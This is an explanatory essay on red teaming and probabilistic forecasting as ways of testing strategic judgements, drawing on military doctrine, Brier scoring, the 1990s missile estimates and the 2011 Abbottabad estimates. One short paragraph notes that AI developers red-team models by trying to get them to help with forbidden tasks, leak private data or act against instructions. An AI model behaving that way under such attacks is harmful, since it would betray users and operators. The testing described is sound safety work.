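# Red teaming and forecasting as tests of strategic judgements about advanced technology

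## What red teaming and forecasting are

Red teaming and forecasting are two ways to test a judgement before the outcome is known. In red teaming, an organisation assigns people to challenge its judgements or plans, or to act as the adversary a plan must withstand. Forecasting, in the strict sense, means stating a probability or a range for an outcome defined well enough that someone can check it by a stated date. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have used red teams since the Cold War. The usual way of scoring forecasts comes from meteorology. Governments and researchers now apply both methods to advanced technology, where the outcome may be many years away, precedents are few, and officials have to commit money long before they learn whether they were right.

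Suppose a defence ministry's analysts write that "a rival will not field this system before 2030", and ministers are about to cancel a countermeasure because of it. A red team would start by examining the analysts' reasons. It might check whether they assume that the rival must develop the engine itself, when it could buy one, or that it will run as many tests as their own country would. Some members might play the rival's programme managers, with the rival's budget and a deadline of 2028, and look for the quickest route. At the end the ministry would have a list of weak assumptions and perhaps a credible account of how the system could arrive early, but probably no numerical probability that it will.

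A forecaster would first decide what "field" means in the sentence. It could mean a first successful test, delivery to a military unit or a public announcement. They would then look up how often similar programmes finished in the time remaining, adjust for what is unusual about this one, and give a probability such as "12 percent by 31 December 2029". They can revise it as news comes in, and it is scored in January 2030. The forecast may come with very little explanation.

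### Challenging one's own side and playing the adversary

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone reach a better-informed decision or produce something more robust. The *Red Team Handbook* from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's red-team school, describes it as a flexible approach to thinking and planning. Trained practitioners, normally working under a charter from an organisation's leaders, question its stated and unstated assumptions, look for information the planners missed and develop alternatives. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming*, by the Australian defence scientists Kardos and Dexter (2017), applies the term to any activity that analyses plans, processes, systems or equipment from one or more other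 perspectives, generally adversarial ones. It traces the name to the Cold War, when American officers took the Soviet side to find ways of defeating American plans, and "red" stood for the communist adversary.

Under the British and American definitions, the purpose of red teaming is to improve decisions, but the definitions don't establish that it does. The British ministry's leading example is the Iraq War. The Chilcot Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, found that the intelligence on Iraqi weapons was overconfident and the planning inadequate. The ministry later wrote that there was "a strong argument" that red teaming could have produced a more robust analysis. That may well be true, but nobody can go back and repeat the analysis with a red team to check.

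The word "independent" also does not fit all red teaming. Earlier editions of the British guidance focused on separate red teams, but the 2021 edition focuses on a "red team mindset", in which individuals apply the techniques to their own daily work, because many organisations lack the time and staff for separate teams. The ministry concedes that arguing against one's own plan "involves some tricky mental gymnastics" and prefers that the challenge come from a colleague who had little part in making the plan. For organisations that set up a separate team, the ministry recommends about six people, including both subject experts and good analysts who know nothing about the subject.

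In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorted red teams into surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates, and panels of experienced outsiders who offer an independent opinion. The last two both examine their own side's reasoning, so the main distinction is between challenging that reasoning and playing the adversary. British doctrine uses a separate term, "red cell", for a team that adopts the adversary's viewpoint. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* reserves "red teaming" for playing the adversary and excludes internal challenge. Readers told that "a red team reviewed the plan" therefore learn rather little unless they know which kind of team it was.

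Playing the adversary is meant to prevent mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons the way one's own side does. The British ministry's example is Pearl Harbor. American officials concluded that Japan would not attack because they knew from intelligence that Japanese leaders thought attacking the United States was risky and doubted they could win a long war. Japanese leaders weighed the same risks differently and expected the Americans to settle quickly. A competent red cell would have argued from the Japanese view of the risks.

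Some adversary teams ignore culture and intentions. Since the early 1970s the US Navy has run a programme that looks for ways an enemy could find and threaten its missile submarines. The Defense Science Board noted that the programme bases its assessments on physics and operational realities, not politics. Such a team can establish what an opponent could do but has no particular means of estimating what the opponent will do, which is a large gap when a judgement specifies a date.

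Challenging one's own reasoning can reveal faults that playing the adversary misses. Gerber, who served on the red team of US Central Command in 2012 and 2013, points out in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026) that a plan can do well in a wargame, a simulated contest against an opposing side, and still rest on a false belief about allied forces, supply or politics. The game tests the plan against enemy moves, and no enemy move will expose a false belief that the organisers have written into the rules.

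### Network security and AI testing

Two other practices share the name "red teaming". The University at Albany, using a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes penetration testing as authorised evaluators imitating real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Security firms also sell a service called red teaming, which The Cyber Scheme (2026), a British industry body, defines as imitating an attack designed to evade detection, in order to test an organisation's defences. This tests the defenders' alertness as well as the software. The Cyber Scheme complains that clients confuse the two services, partly because they believe red teaming is the "better" one. Kardos and Dexter also note that people sometimes call cyber red teaming penetration testing.

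AI developers use the term "red teaming" for adversarial testing of a model. Testers write prompts or build automated attackers to try to make the model help with forbidden tasks, reveal private data or act against its instructions.

Testers of networks and models learn quickly whether an attack worked, for example whether an intruder reached the file server. Strategic red teams usually don't. A team that attacks a judgement about 2030 may have to wait until 2030 to find out, and even then it will have shown only that the analysts' reasoning had holes, which doesn't mean their conclusion was wrong.

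### Common techniques

Red teams rely heavily on structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures meant to expose and check an analyst's reasoning. For example, in a key assumptions check, as Kardos and Dexter describe it, analysts list everything their argument takes for granted. They ask what supports each assumption and what would make it false, then classify it as well supported, correct with caveats, or unsupported.

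In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against a favoured judgement, whatever they believe themselves. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where from 1587 an official argued against each candidate for sainthood. In the US Army version, the advocate states the opposite of the judgement, builds the best case for that opposite view from the same evidence and new evidence, and then attacks the original reasons. In the example, the advocate would have to argue that the rival *will* field the system before 2030. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a group that treats the exercise as a formality can end up more confident than before, because its plan seems to have passed a test.

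In a premortem, members of a group assume that their plan has failed and explain why. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, which took the method from the psychologist Gary Klein, has participants write their reasons alone before anyone speaks, so that the first speaker does not set the agenda. In the British version, the group also traces each immediate cause of failure back through earlier causes until it reaches a decision the planners control. To test a judgement instead of a plan, the group would imagine that it is 2030 and the system has been in service for a year.

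NATO calls much the same family of methods "alternative analysis". It defines the term as the "deliberate application of independent, critical thought and alternative perspective to improve decision ...", a definition that derives largely from an earlier edition of the British guide.

In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of decision-makers and talk through a scenario as it unfolds. Kardos and Dexter describe small groups working on paper for a day or two, with a red team to dispute their answers. The exercise can show how officials might respond to a rival's sudden deployment, but the players' responses are not evidence that the deployment is likely, because the organisers choose the scenario.

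Kardos and Dexter write that the validity of such techniques is well established, and cite a manual on them. As a check, they recommend having an outsider confirm that the questions are clear and will yield the output the organisers want. This is sensible advice for running an exercise, but following it does not test whether the resulting judgements come true more often. Testing that requires controlled trials or scored forecasts.

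### Forecasts and their scores

Nobody can score "will not field this system before 2030" as it stands. Resolving a question means establishing what happened, so a resolvable question specifies the event, the deadline and the source that will decide the answer. An example is "Will the US Department of Defense's annual report, in any edition published by 31 December 2029, list the system as deployed with at least one operational unit?" The drawback of this precision is that if the rival deployed the system in secret, the question would resolve "no" even though what ministers feared had happened.

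Forecasters commonly begin from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. If 40 earlier programmes had reached the stage the rival's programme has reached, and 6 of them fielded a weapon within three years, the base rate would be 15 percent. But if 10 of the 40 had foreign help, and 4 of those 10 did so in that time, the relevant figure may be 40 percent for a rival that also has foreign help. Much of the disagreement over forecasts about a new technology is about which past cases are comparable, and a red team may be well placed to argue about this.

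Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 80 percent to a hundred different events, about eighty of them should occur. The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 0.8 to an event that happens scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. One who said 0.5 scores 0.25, and one who said 0.2 scores 0.64. Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive: 0.99 on something that fails to happen costs about 0.98, where a cautious 0.6 would have cost 0.36. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", so it runs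 from 0 to 2, and a reader has to halve such scores before comparing them with these.)

The score also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change $p(1-p)$, which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The other term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while rounding up to 1 raises it to 0.20.

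A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If 30 percent of the events in a set happen, a person who answers "30 percent" every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but has given the same probability to the events that happen as to those that do not. A better forecaster gives high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to the rest.

Forecasting works best as a test when there are many questions and short waits. A strategic judgement usually concerns one outcome that is years away, and a single good score could be luck. A partial remedy is to ask about earlier steps, such as whether the rival will test an engine by mid-2027. Gerber would use forecasts in roughly this way, as a warning that planners should reconsider an assumption when probabilities concerning an ally's capacity or a regime's stability move away from it. This helps only if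 the earlier steps predict the later outcome.

### What makes one judgement better than another

One judgement can be more accurate than another, better calibrated, more coherent, more open to inspection or more useful for a decision. Improving one of these qualities does not necessarily improve the others, as a US dispute over missiles in the 1990s illustrates.

In 1995 US intelligence agencies made a judgement of the same form as the one about 2030. They wrote in the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* that no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. On the usual reading they were right. North Korea, the country that worried Washington most, first flight-tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, seven years after the period ended.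 If the agencies' unqualified wording is treated as a probability of zero, their Brier score is 0, the best possible.

But Congress's audit office, the GAO, had already criticised the estimate. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) observed that the main judgement was stated with 100 percent certainty, which the estimate's own caveats and acknowledged intelligence gaps did not support. The later outcome does not refute this criticism, because even if the evidence had warranted a 10 percent chance of such a missile, the overconfident judgement would still have proved right nine times in ten. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term outcome bias for judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by its quality at the time. Only a long run of similar estimates could show whether the agencies' certainty was well calibrated.

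GAO's complaint was about coherence, the requirement that a person's probabilities fit together. A headline cannot coherently express certainty when the text below it is full of doubt, just as the chance of a missile by 2028 cannot exceed the chance of one by 2030. The auditors could make the complaint because the estimate's drafters had written down their caveats. Openness to inspection is useful in practice because it lets a critic find the step that fails.

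The larger challenge came in July 1998 from the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, a nine-member panel chaired by Donald Rumsfeld. The Defense Science Board later cited it as a devil's-advocate red team that had examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The commissioners unanimously concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten.

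This is incomplete as a forecast because it is conditional on a decision, and the commissioners did not estimate how likely that decision was. A reader who gave the decision a 20 percent chance, and success within five years of it a 90 percent chance, would put the chance of a missile by that route at 18 percent. Another reader who accepted the same 90 percent but thought the decision nearly certain would put it close to 90 percent. The commissioners added that the United States might not know for several years that a decision had been made, so it might not know when the five years had begun.

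The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* called the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". Five years after 1998, neither North Korea nor Iran had such a missile. A defender could answer that the decision must have come later. The association argues that the commissioners had also described both countries as already pursuing missiles to threaten American territory, which led readers to think the five years had begun. The critics have the stronger case about the impression the report left, but the literal claim is nearly impossible to test, which is a separate flaw.

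The agencies still changed their official judgement. They took the commission's recommendations into account in their 1999 estimate, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, and used missile contractors to help work out what designs hostile states could pursue. The Los Angeles Times, in *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns*, reported that the agencies were for the first time presenting what enemies could do over 15 years, not only what analysts thought most likely. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) thought this made the estimate worse. It cited a passage in the estimate noting that some analysts thought the emphasis on what countries "could" develop gave too much credence to implausible developments.

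The change made the estimates easier to inspect, but there is no sign that it made anyone's expectation of when a missile would arrive more accurate. The commissioners were right that the agencies could miss things. In August 1998, weeks after their report, North Korea launched a rocket with a third stage that US intelligence had not known about. In the 1999 estimate, the agencies were more open about such gaps, set possible and likely developments side by side, and recorded dissent. But the 1995 judgement, which the commission had set out to overturn, came true.

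Usefulness is harder to define because it depends on who is deciding what. An official who must order a defence eight years ahead may reasonably act on a 10 percent chance that a rival will build a weapon, so a sound account of what the rival could build is useful to that official even if the rival never builds it. A report can also be influential without being useful. The Arms Control Association credits the Rumsfeld report with helping to end the treaty that limited missile defences, but a misleading report could have had the same effect.

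An accurate challenge may also fail to change a plan. Gerber recounts that in 2013 Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces would hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. Kabul fell in 2021 and Assad lasted until the end of 2024, so the team's doubts were in the right direction both times. The planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no procedure for building them into the plans. By Gerber's account, though, the team had argued that Afghan forces *might* not be capable and that Assad *could* prove durable. Claims worded this way cannot be scored, and they would have been equally consistent with the opposite outcome.

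A red team that changes its audience's minds has shown that it was persuasive, but not that it made their judgements more accurate. Suppose a minister gives a rival's system a 20 percent chance of arriving before 2030, then raises the estimate to 50 percent after hearing a devil's advocate. If the system arrives in time, the minister's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.25. If it does not, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.25. The advocate was assigned to argue for an early arrival and would have done so in either case. To find out whether such challenges help, someone has to record probabilities before and after the red team reports, for many judgements, and compare their accuracy once the questions resolve.

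## How a red team's findings are combined with forecasts: the search for bin Laden and a worked example

Recording probabilities before and after a red team reports takes some planning, because someone has to connect the red team's arguments to the forecasters' numbers. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a paper for the US research institute RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend that intelligence analysts add forecasting to the techniques they already use, including red team analysis and scenario planning, rather than replace those techniques with it.

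*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) explains why neither method is enough alone. Much of what it says about scenario planning, in which planners imagine several detailed futures, also applies to a red team's account of how a plan could fail. A scenario can make officials consider something they had overlooked, but it doesn't show how likely that thing is. People also tend to find a good story more likely than they should. Each added detail makes a story less probable, yet people may rate a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than a war with China from any cause. Forecasts are too narrow on their own. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by 31 December, but officials usually want to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades, and nobody can define that precisely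 enough to score a forecast of it.

To remedy this, Scoblic and Tetlock propose writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario. RAND had described four possible Chinas in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". For the triumphant one, Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. If the forecasts across a cluster move in the same direction, officials have a reason to revisit their strategy before any of the events has happened.

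### The combined procedure

With a red team in place of the scenario planners, the procedure has six steps:

1. Analysts rewrite the judgement as one or more resolvable questions. Scoblic and Tetlock use a "clairvoyance test": a person who could see the future should be able to answer without asking what the question means.
2. Forecasters answer separately, before they talk to one another or to the red team, and write down their reasons.
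3. The red team attacks the assumptions behind those reasons and proposes other routes to the outcome.
4. The forecasters turn each serious finding into conditional forecasts, as others have done for AI and biological weapons: how likely is the outcome if the red team is right, and how likely if it is wrong? They also choose warning signs, which are observable events that would be more likely if the red team is right.
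5. The forecasters give a second set of probabilities, and revise them as the warning signs appear or fail to appear.
6. Once the question resolves, someone scores both sets.

The red team describes a possible route, and the forecasters estimate how likely it is. People who have spent a month working out how a rival could field a weapon early are likely to be poor judges of whether it will, for the reason Scoblic and Tetlock give about vivid stories. It also helps to withhold the red team's report from some forecasters. Comparing their second forecasts with those of the forecasters who read it helps show whether the report improved the forecasts or whether they improved only because more news had arrived.

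Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, describe a similar sequence that RAND developed with the forecasting platform Metaculus. They start from scenarios, identify the forces driving each one, and look for signals that those forces are getting stronger or weaker. They turn the signals into questions and keep those with the highest value of information, meaning the ones whose answers would tell them most (researchers use the same idea to measure cruxes in disputes about AI risk). When a question resolves in a surprising way, they re-examine the assumptions that made it surprising. They call the approach exploratory. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already used crowd forecasts to track trends in technology and US-China relations and linked them to scenarios.

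In the early 1960s American intelligence officials were already drawing up a list of possible warning signs of an attack by the Soviet Union and China, such as large troop manoeuvres. Scoblic and Tetlock see two weaknesses in such lists. People who have imagined an attack tend to see signs of it everywhere, and analysts are not very good at telling which signs matter as events happen. Turning the signs into forecasting questions helps with the first problem. A precise question leaves no room to argue afterwards about what counts as "large", and the people writing the questions can include some that would count against the scenario.

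It helps less with the second. One of their proposed signs of a triumphant China is that a Chinese state television network overtakes Voice of America among African audiences. Forecasters can score that question in a few years, but nobody can check how it relates to China's position in 2050 until that year. The link between a sign and the outcome is therefore a good target for a red team too.

### A worked example

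In the earlier example, a ministry's analysts think a rival will not field a certain weapon before 2030. The ministry's forecasters first put the chance of fielding by then at 10 percent. They all assume the rival has to develop the engine itself. The red team then finds a foreign manufacturer that might be willing to sell one.

Call this second route "open" if the rival could actually buy the engine. The forecasters study the red team's case and judge it 30 percent likely that the route is open. They think fielding is 40 percent likely if it is open and 10 percent likely if it is not. The new forecast weights each conditional forecast by the chance that its condition holds:

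$$P(\text{fielded}) = (0.3 \times 0.4) + (0.7 \times 0.1) = 0.19$$

The red team's discovery nearly doubles the forecast, from 10 to 19 percent. Writing the forecast this way also shows people where they disagree. An analyst who thinks the manufacturer's government would almost certainly block the sale, and so gives the route only a 10 percent chance of being open, would forecast 13 percent.

The increase is justified only if the original forecast left out the second route. Suppose the 10 percent came from a base rate that included some programmes that had succeeded by buying foreign engines. The forecast would then already account for that route, and raising it would count the route twice. If the route is still 30 percent likely to be open, and fielding is still four times as likely when it is, the forecast would have to be about 21 percent with the route open and 5 percent with it closed,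 to give a weighted average of 10 percent. The red team would have explained where some of the risk comes from but given no reason to raise the overall forecast. If a ministry skips this check, nearly every red team will push its forecasts up, because a clever team can always think of another route.

Next the forecasters choose a warning sign: a delegation from the rival's aerospace ministry visits the manufacturer before July 2027. They think such a visit has a 0.6 chance of being seen if the route is open and a 0.1 chance if it is not, since delegations also travel to buy airliners. If the visit happens, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the route is open:

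$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{visit}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{(0.3 \times 0.6) + (0.7 \times 0.1)} = \frac{0.18}{0.25} = 0.72$$

The forecast of fielding rises with it:

$$P(\text{fielded} \mid \text{visit}) = (0.72 \times 0.4) + (0.28 \times 0.1) = 0.316$$

or about 32 percent.

This last step assumes that once the forecasters know whether the rival can buy the engine, learning about the visit would not change their forecast of whether the weapon will arrive in time. That could easily be false. The delegation might have travelled because the rival's leaders had just doubled the programme's budget, which would speed up work on the weapon whichever engine it used. If that news raised the two conditional forecasts from 40 and 10 percent to 50 and 20 percent, the answer would be about 42 percent, not 32.

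If nobody has seen a visit by July 2027, the probability that the route is open falls to 16 percent, and the forecast of fielding falls to about 15 percent. A visit had a 25 percent chance of being seen, so the average of the two possible forecasts is a quarter of 31.6 percent plus three-quarters of 14.8 percent, or 19 percent, which was the original forecast. The two must match, because forecasters who expect their number to be higher next year, on average, should raise it today. Teams that raise their forecasts when warning signs appear, but forget to lower them when the signs don't appear, will see their forecasts drift upwards for no good reason.

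If the weapon arrives before 2030, the revised forecast of 19 percent gets a better Brier score than the original 10 percent, 0.66 against 0.81. If it doesn't, the original does slightly better, 0.01 against 0.04. The revised forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance was above 14.5 percent, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

### The estimates of 2011

In 2010 the CIA tracked a man it believed to be a courier for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Surveillance showed a tall man who walked in the yard almost every day, but nobody could identify him. According to Time's *How It Went Down*, about 40 intelligence reviews between August 2010 and April 2011 examined competing explanations, including that the man was someone else. By spring 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send special forces. His advisers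 gave him probabilities that bin Laden was there, and the case is an unusually well-documented example of a decision-maker receiving a red team's estimate alongside others.

The best-known account of the estimates comes from the journalist Mark Bowden. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) relies on it. At a meeting in March 2011, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that they had found him as high as 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60 percent. Most of the others said about 80 percent, and a few said 40 or even 30.

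Other accounts give different figures, including for the team leader, whom several of them call "John". Kompas (2011) reported that John's confidence went no higher than 80 percent. The journalist Bob Woodward, whose reporting emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011) quotes at length, wrote of several assessments between 60 and 80 percent. He attributed a figure of about 40 percent to Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center. When someone at the meeting objected that this was rather low, Leiter replied that it was "38 percent better than we have ever had before".

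The red team's estimates are also unclear. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute the lowest estimate, 30 or 40 percent, to a red team instructed to be sceptical. The chronology in *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear* (Hickok, 2014) does not fit this well, because it places the estimates of 30 to 40 percent at a meeting on 29 March, almost four weeks before the red team began its work on 25 April. That team had 48 hours, and its members' estimates ranged from 40 to 60 percent. Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid, recalls the same range in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* and says Leiter presented it. Hickok calls the April exercise the "final" one, so an earlier red team may have produced the lower figures.

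The accounts also differ on who ordered the April review and what the team's task was. Hickok writes that the CIA decided on it, while McRaven recalls that Obama asked Leiter for it. Associated Press (2011) also reported that Obama convened the team, to take a fresh look at the evidence. But WHYY's *Obama’s decision-making on bin-Laden raid*, which follows the journalist Peter Bergen, says the members were ordered to give every reason to think bin Laden was not there. These are quite different tasks, and the written record may never show which one the team had, because officials, for secrecy, kept almost nothing on paper. McRaven acknowledged ten years later that personal accounts of the period, including his own, might blur the details.

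### One figure or a range

By Bowden's account, Obama complained that the range of numbers gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he should have received one number, and that a range always implies one anyway.

Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two urns. In one, 40 percent of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80 percent. You draw from one urn without knowing which it is, and win a prize if the marble is red. Your chance of winning is 60 percent. If you act as though it were lower, you are treating the 40 percent urn as more likely, which contradicts your belief that you can't tell them apart. If you think you are twice as likely to be drawing from the 80 percent urn, your chance is 67 percent. By the same reasoning, a president who found estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent equally credible should have acted on their average,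 69 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that Obama, who settled on about 50, implicitly gave too much weight to the low estimates. They think he may have leaned towards caution, or followed a common habit of answering "fifty-fifty" when a question is complicated.

Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both initially see a 5 percent chance that one country will attack another this year. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. The combined estimate should be higher than either, because each analyst is missing evidence that alarmed the other. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether an attack is coming, Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent, while the average is 35 percent. They think averaging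 was reasonable for Abbottabad, since the main participants probably knew the same basic facts. Morell told Bowden that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that the differences came from past experience. Morell's own caution came from the CIA's mistaken judgement in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

A single figure doesn't show how solid the estimate is. Intelligence agencies usually add a label of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser want to replace the label with a statement of the estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move if officials waited for more information. They describe three situations in which analysts put the chance at 70 percent today but have different expectations about the coming month.

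| Outlook for new information | What the analysts may believe in a month |
|---|---|
| None to come | 60, 70 or 80 percent, all equally likely |
| Small changes likely | 80 percent (a 75 percent chance), 50 percent (a 20 percent chance) or 0 (a 5 percent chance) |
| Decisive information possible | 100 percent (a 35 percent chance), 70 percent (a 50 percent chance) or 0 (a 15 percent chance) |

The possible future estimates average 70 percent in every row, for the same reason that the weapon forecasts had to average 19. But the case for waiting is weak in the top row and strong in the bottom one, where waiting has an even chance of revealing the answer.

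Obama faced this question in April 2011. McRaven wanted a dark night and cool air for the helicopters, and expected that missing the first half of May would delay the raid by about four months, with a risk of leaks throughout. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told the White House that the agency was probably near the limit of what it could learn soon. Obama's situation therefore looked most like the top row of the table, which he could not have learned from a label of "medium confidence".

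In a 2014 radio interview, WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, Friedman explained how he would have briefed the president. He would have given a 65 percent chance that bin Laden was there, said that personal estimates ran from 40 to 95 percent, and added that after some nine months and 40 reviews the figure was unlikely to improve much. The article, by contrast, recommends giving one estimate and one statement of responsiveness, without a range. The interviewer pointed out that a president would immediately want to know who had given the low estimates. Friedman agreed and said that the president should want to know.

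The economists John Kay and Mervyn King are much less convinced that numbers help. In *The Point Of Probabilities* they cite Obama's later remark that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. They think that when Obama told his advisers it was "50-50" and "a flip of the coin", he was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not estimating the probability at 0.5. They say Friedman and Zeckhauser misread him.

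Most of the other evidence about Obama's words favours Friedman and Zeckhauser on this narrow point. According to Hickok, Obama concluded at the last full meeting, on 28 April, that it was "fifty-fifty that he's there", which is a statement about bin Laden's location. The Washington Times reported that he called it "a 55/45 situation" in a television interview a week after the raid. Ahmad (2020), in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad*, found a similar description in Obama's memoir. But according to Perry, in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, Robert Gates, then defence secretary, remembers the phrase as "a 50/50 crapshoot any way you look at it", which sounds more like Kay and King's version. Obama probably meant a very rough probability.

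Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who appeared on the same radio programme as Friedman, objected more broadly that a figure like 67 percent suggests analysts know the answer when they don't. CIA analysts learned to use phrases such as "highly likely" for this reason. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that such phrases obscure more than numbers do. An official who hears that the chance of terrorists seizing a nuclear weapon is "remote" can't tell whether that means one in ten or one in a million.

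They have the better argument about the decision itself. If Obama thought that raiding the wrong house would do twice as much harm as finding bin Laden would do good, then, leaving aside the chance of a military failure, he should have gone ahead only if the chance that bin Laden was there was above two-thirds. An estimate of 69 percent would have favoured the raid, but one of 50 percent would not. Any president has to make a comparison of this kind, even if he does so without numbers. By going ahead at what he called fifty-fifty, Obama implied that he thought the gain was at least as large as the loss.

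But Kay and King are right that combining several opinions into one number can lose information. A president given only the average of Morell's 60 and the team leader's 95 would not learn that one adviser was thinking about Iraq and the other had spent years on this hunt. Weighting the opinions also takes judgement. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that any method of rating advisers' credibility will be subjective and contentious, but they insist that analysts are better placed to do it than the president. Friedman's spoken version keeps the range and includes an invitation to ask who believes what, which answers much of Kay and King's objection.

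### What an assigned sceptic's number is worth

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the red team's estimate should have counted for less than the others, because the team had instructions to interpret the evidence sceptically. Bayes' rule shows how much less. Suppose a devil's advocate whose job is to argue that the target is absent produces a low estimate 90 percent of the time when the target is there, and 95 percent of the time when he is not. An official who starts at 70 percent and hears a low estimate should move to

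$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.90}{(0.7 \times 0.90) + (0.3 \times 0.95)} = \frac{0.63}{0.915} \approx 0.69$$

The advocate's estimate should shift the official's probability by only about one percentage point, because the official already expected it to be low.

If the reviewer is instead free to reach any conclusion, and gives a low estimate 20 percent of the time when the target is there and 60 percent of the time when he is not, then a low estimate should move the same official from 70 percent to 44. A devil's advocate is also informative when he admits that the target is probably there after all. With the advocate's figures above, that admission would raise the official from 70 percent to 82.

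How much weight the red team's estimate deserved in 2011 depends on what its members were asked to do, and the accounts differ on that. If they were ordered to argue that bin Laden was absent, as WHYY reports, Obama should have largely ignored their percentages. If Obama asked Leiter for an honest second opinion, as McRaven remembers, 40 to 60 percent was a serious estimate from well-informed people and deserved weight. Similarly, if the low figures in March came from advisers who simply found the evidence thin, Friedman and Zeckhauser's reason for discounting them doesn't apply.

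WHYY's version of the assignment is also flawed because it combined two questions. The team had to argue both that the raid was a bad idea and that bin Laden was not in the house. The raid could be a bad idea even if he was there, if the Pakistani army was likely to surround the compound, and it could be a good idea even if the chance that he was there was only 50 percent. Forecasters are given separate, resolvable questions partly to avoid combining judgements in this way.

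An official who discounts a sceptic's estimate should still listen to the sceptic's reasons. According to Hickok, the April team developed three alternative explanations. Bin Laden might have used the compound but not be living there now, another al-Qaeda leader might be living there, or the courier might have left al-Qaeda and be working for an unknown criminal. The team found the first explanation the most convincing. The Associated Press reported that the team's doubts came mainly from the number of visitors, which seemed too great a risk for a man in hiding.

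Forecasters can weigh the visitors as evidence by asking how likely so many visitors would be if bin Laden lived in the compound, and how likely if he did not. Someone who answered 30 percent and 60 percent should lower a 70 percent estimate that he lived there to 54 percent. Someone who thought a household of that size would have that many visitors in either case should not change the estimate. The calculation is the same whether or not a devil's advocate first mentioned the visitors, as long as the observation is accurate and the advocate has not left out observations that point the other way.

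The red team's range seems to have had an effect at the White House. McRaven recalls hearing "40%" and thinking that the mission was off. Obama gave his fifty-fifty estimate at the meeting where he heard the red team's results, and 50 is the middle of the team's range, though he may have held that view for weeks. If the results lowered his estimate from something like the 69 percent average, they made it less accurate on this occasion, with a Brier score of 0.25 instead of about 0.10. He still approved the raid the next morning.

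### Judging the estimates after the raid

American special forces found and killed bin Laden in the compound on 1 May 2011, Washington time, so the question resolved "yes". The Brier score is 0.0025 for the team leader's estimate of 95 percent, 0.16 for Morell's 60 percent, and 0.49 for an estimate of 30 percent.

Bin Laden's presence does little to show that the team leader had read the evidence best. Whenever an event happens, the person who gave it the highest probability gets the best score, however they arrived at the number. An analyst who said "95 percent" about every suspicious compound in Pakistan would have scored just as well on this one. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that 95 percent and 60 percent were equally likely to be the right reading of the evidence. Learning that bin Laden was there should raise that observer's confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to 61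 percent, because he was likely to be there on either reading.

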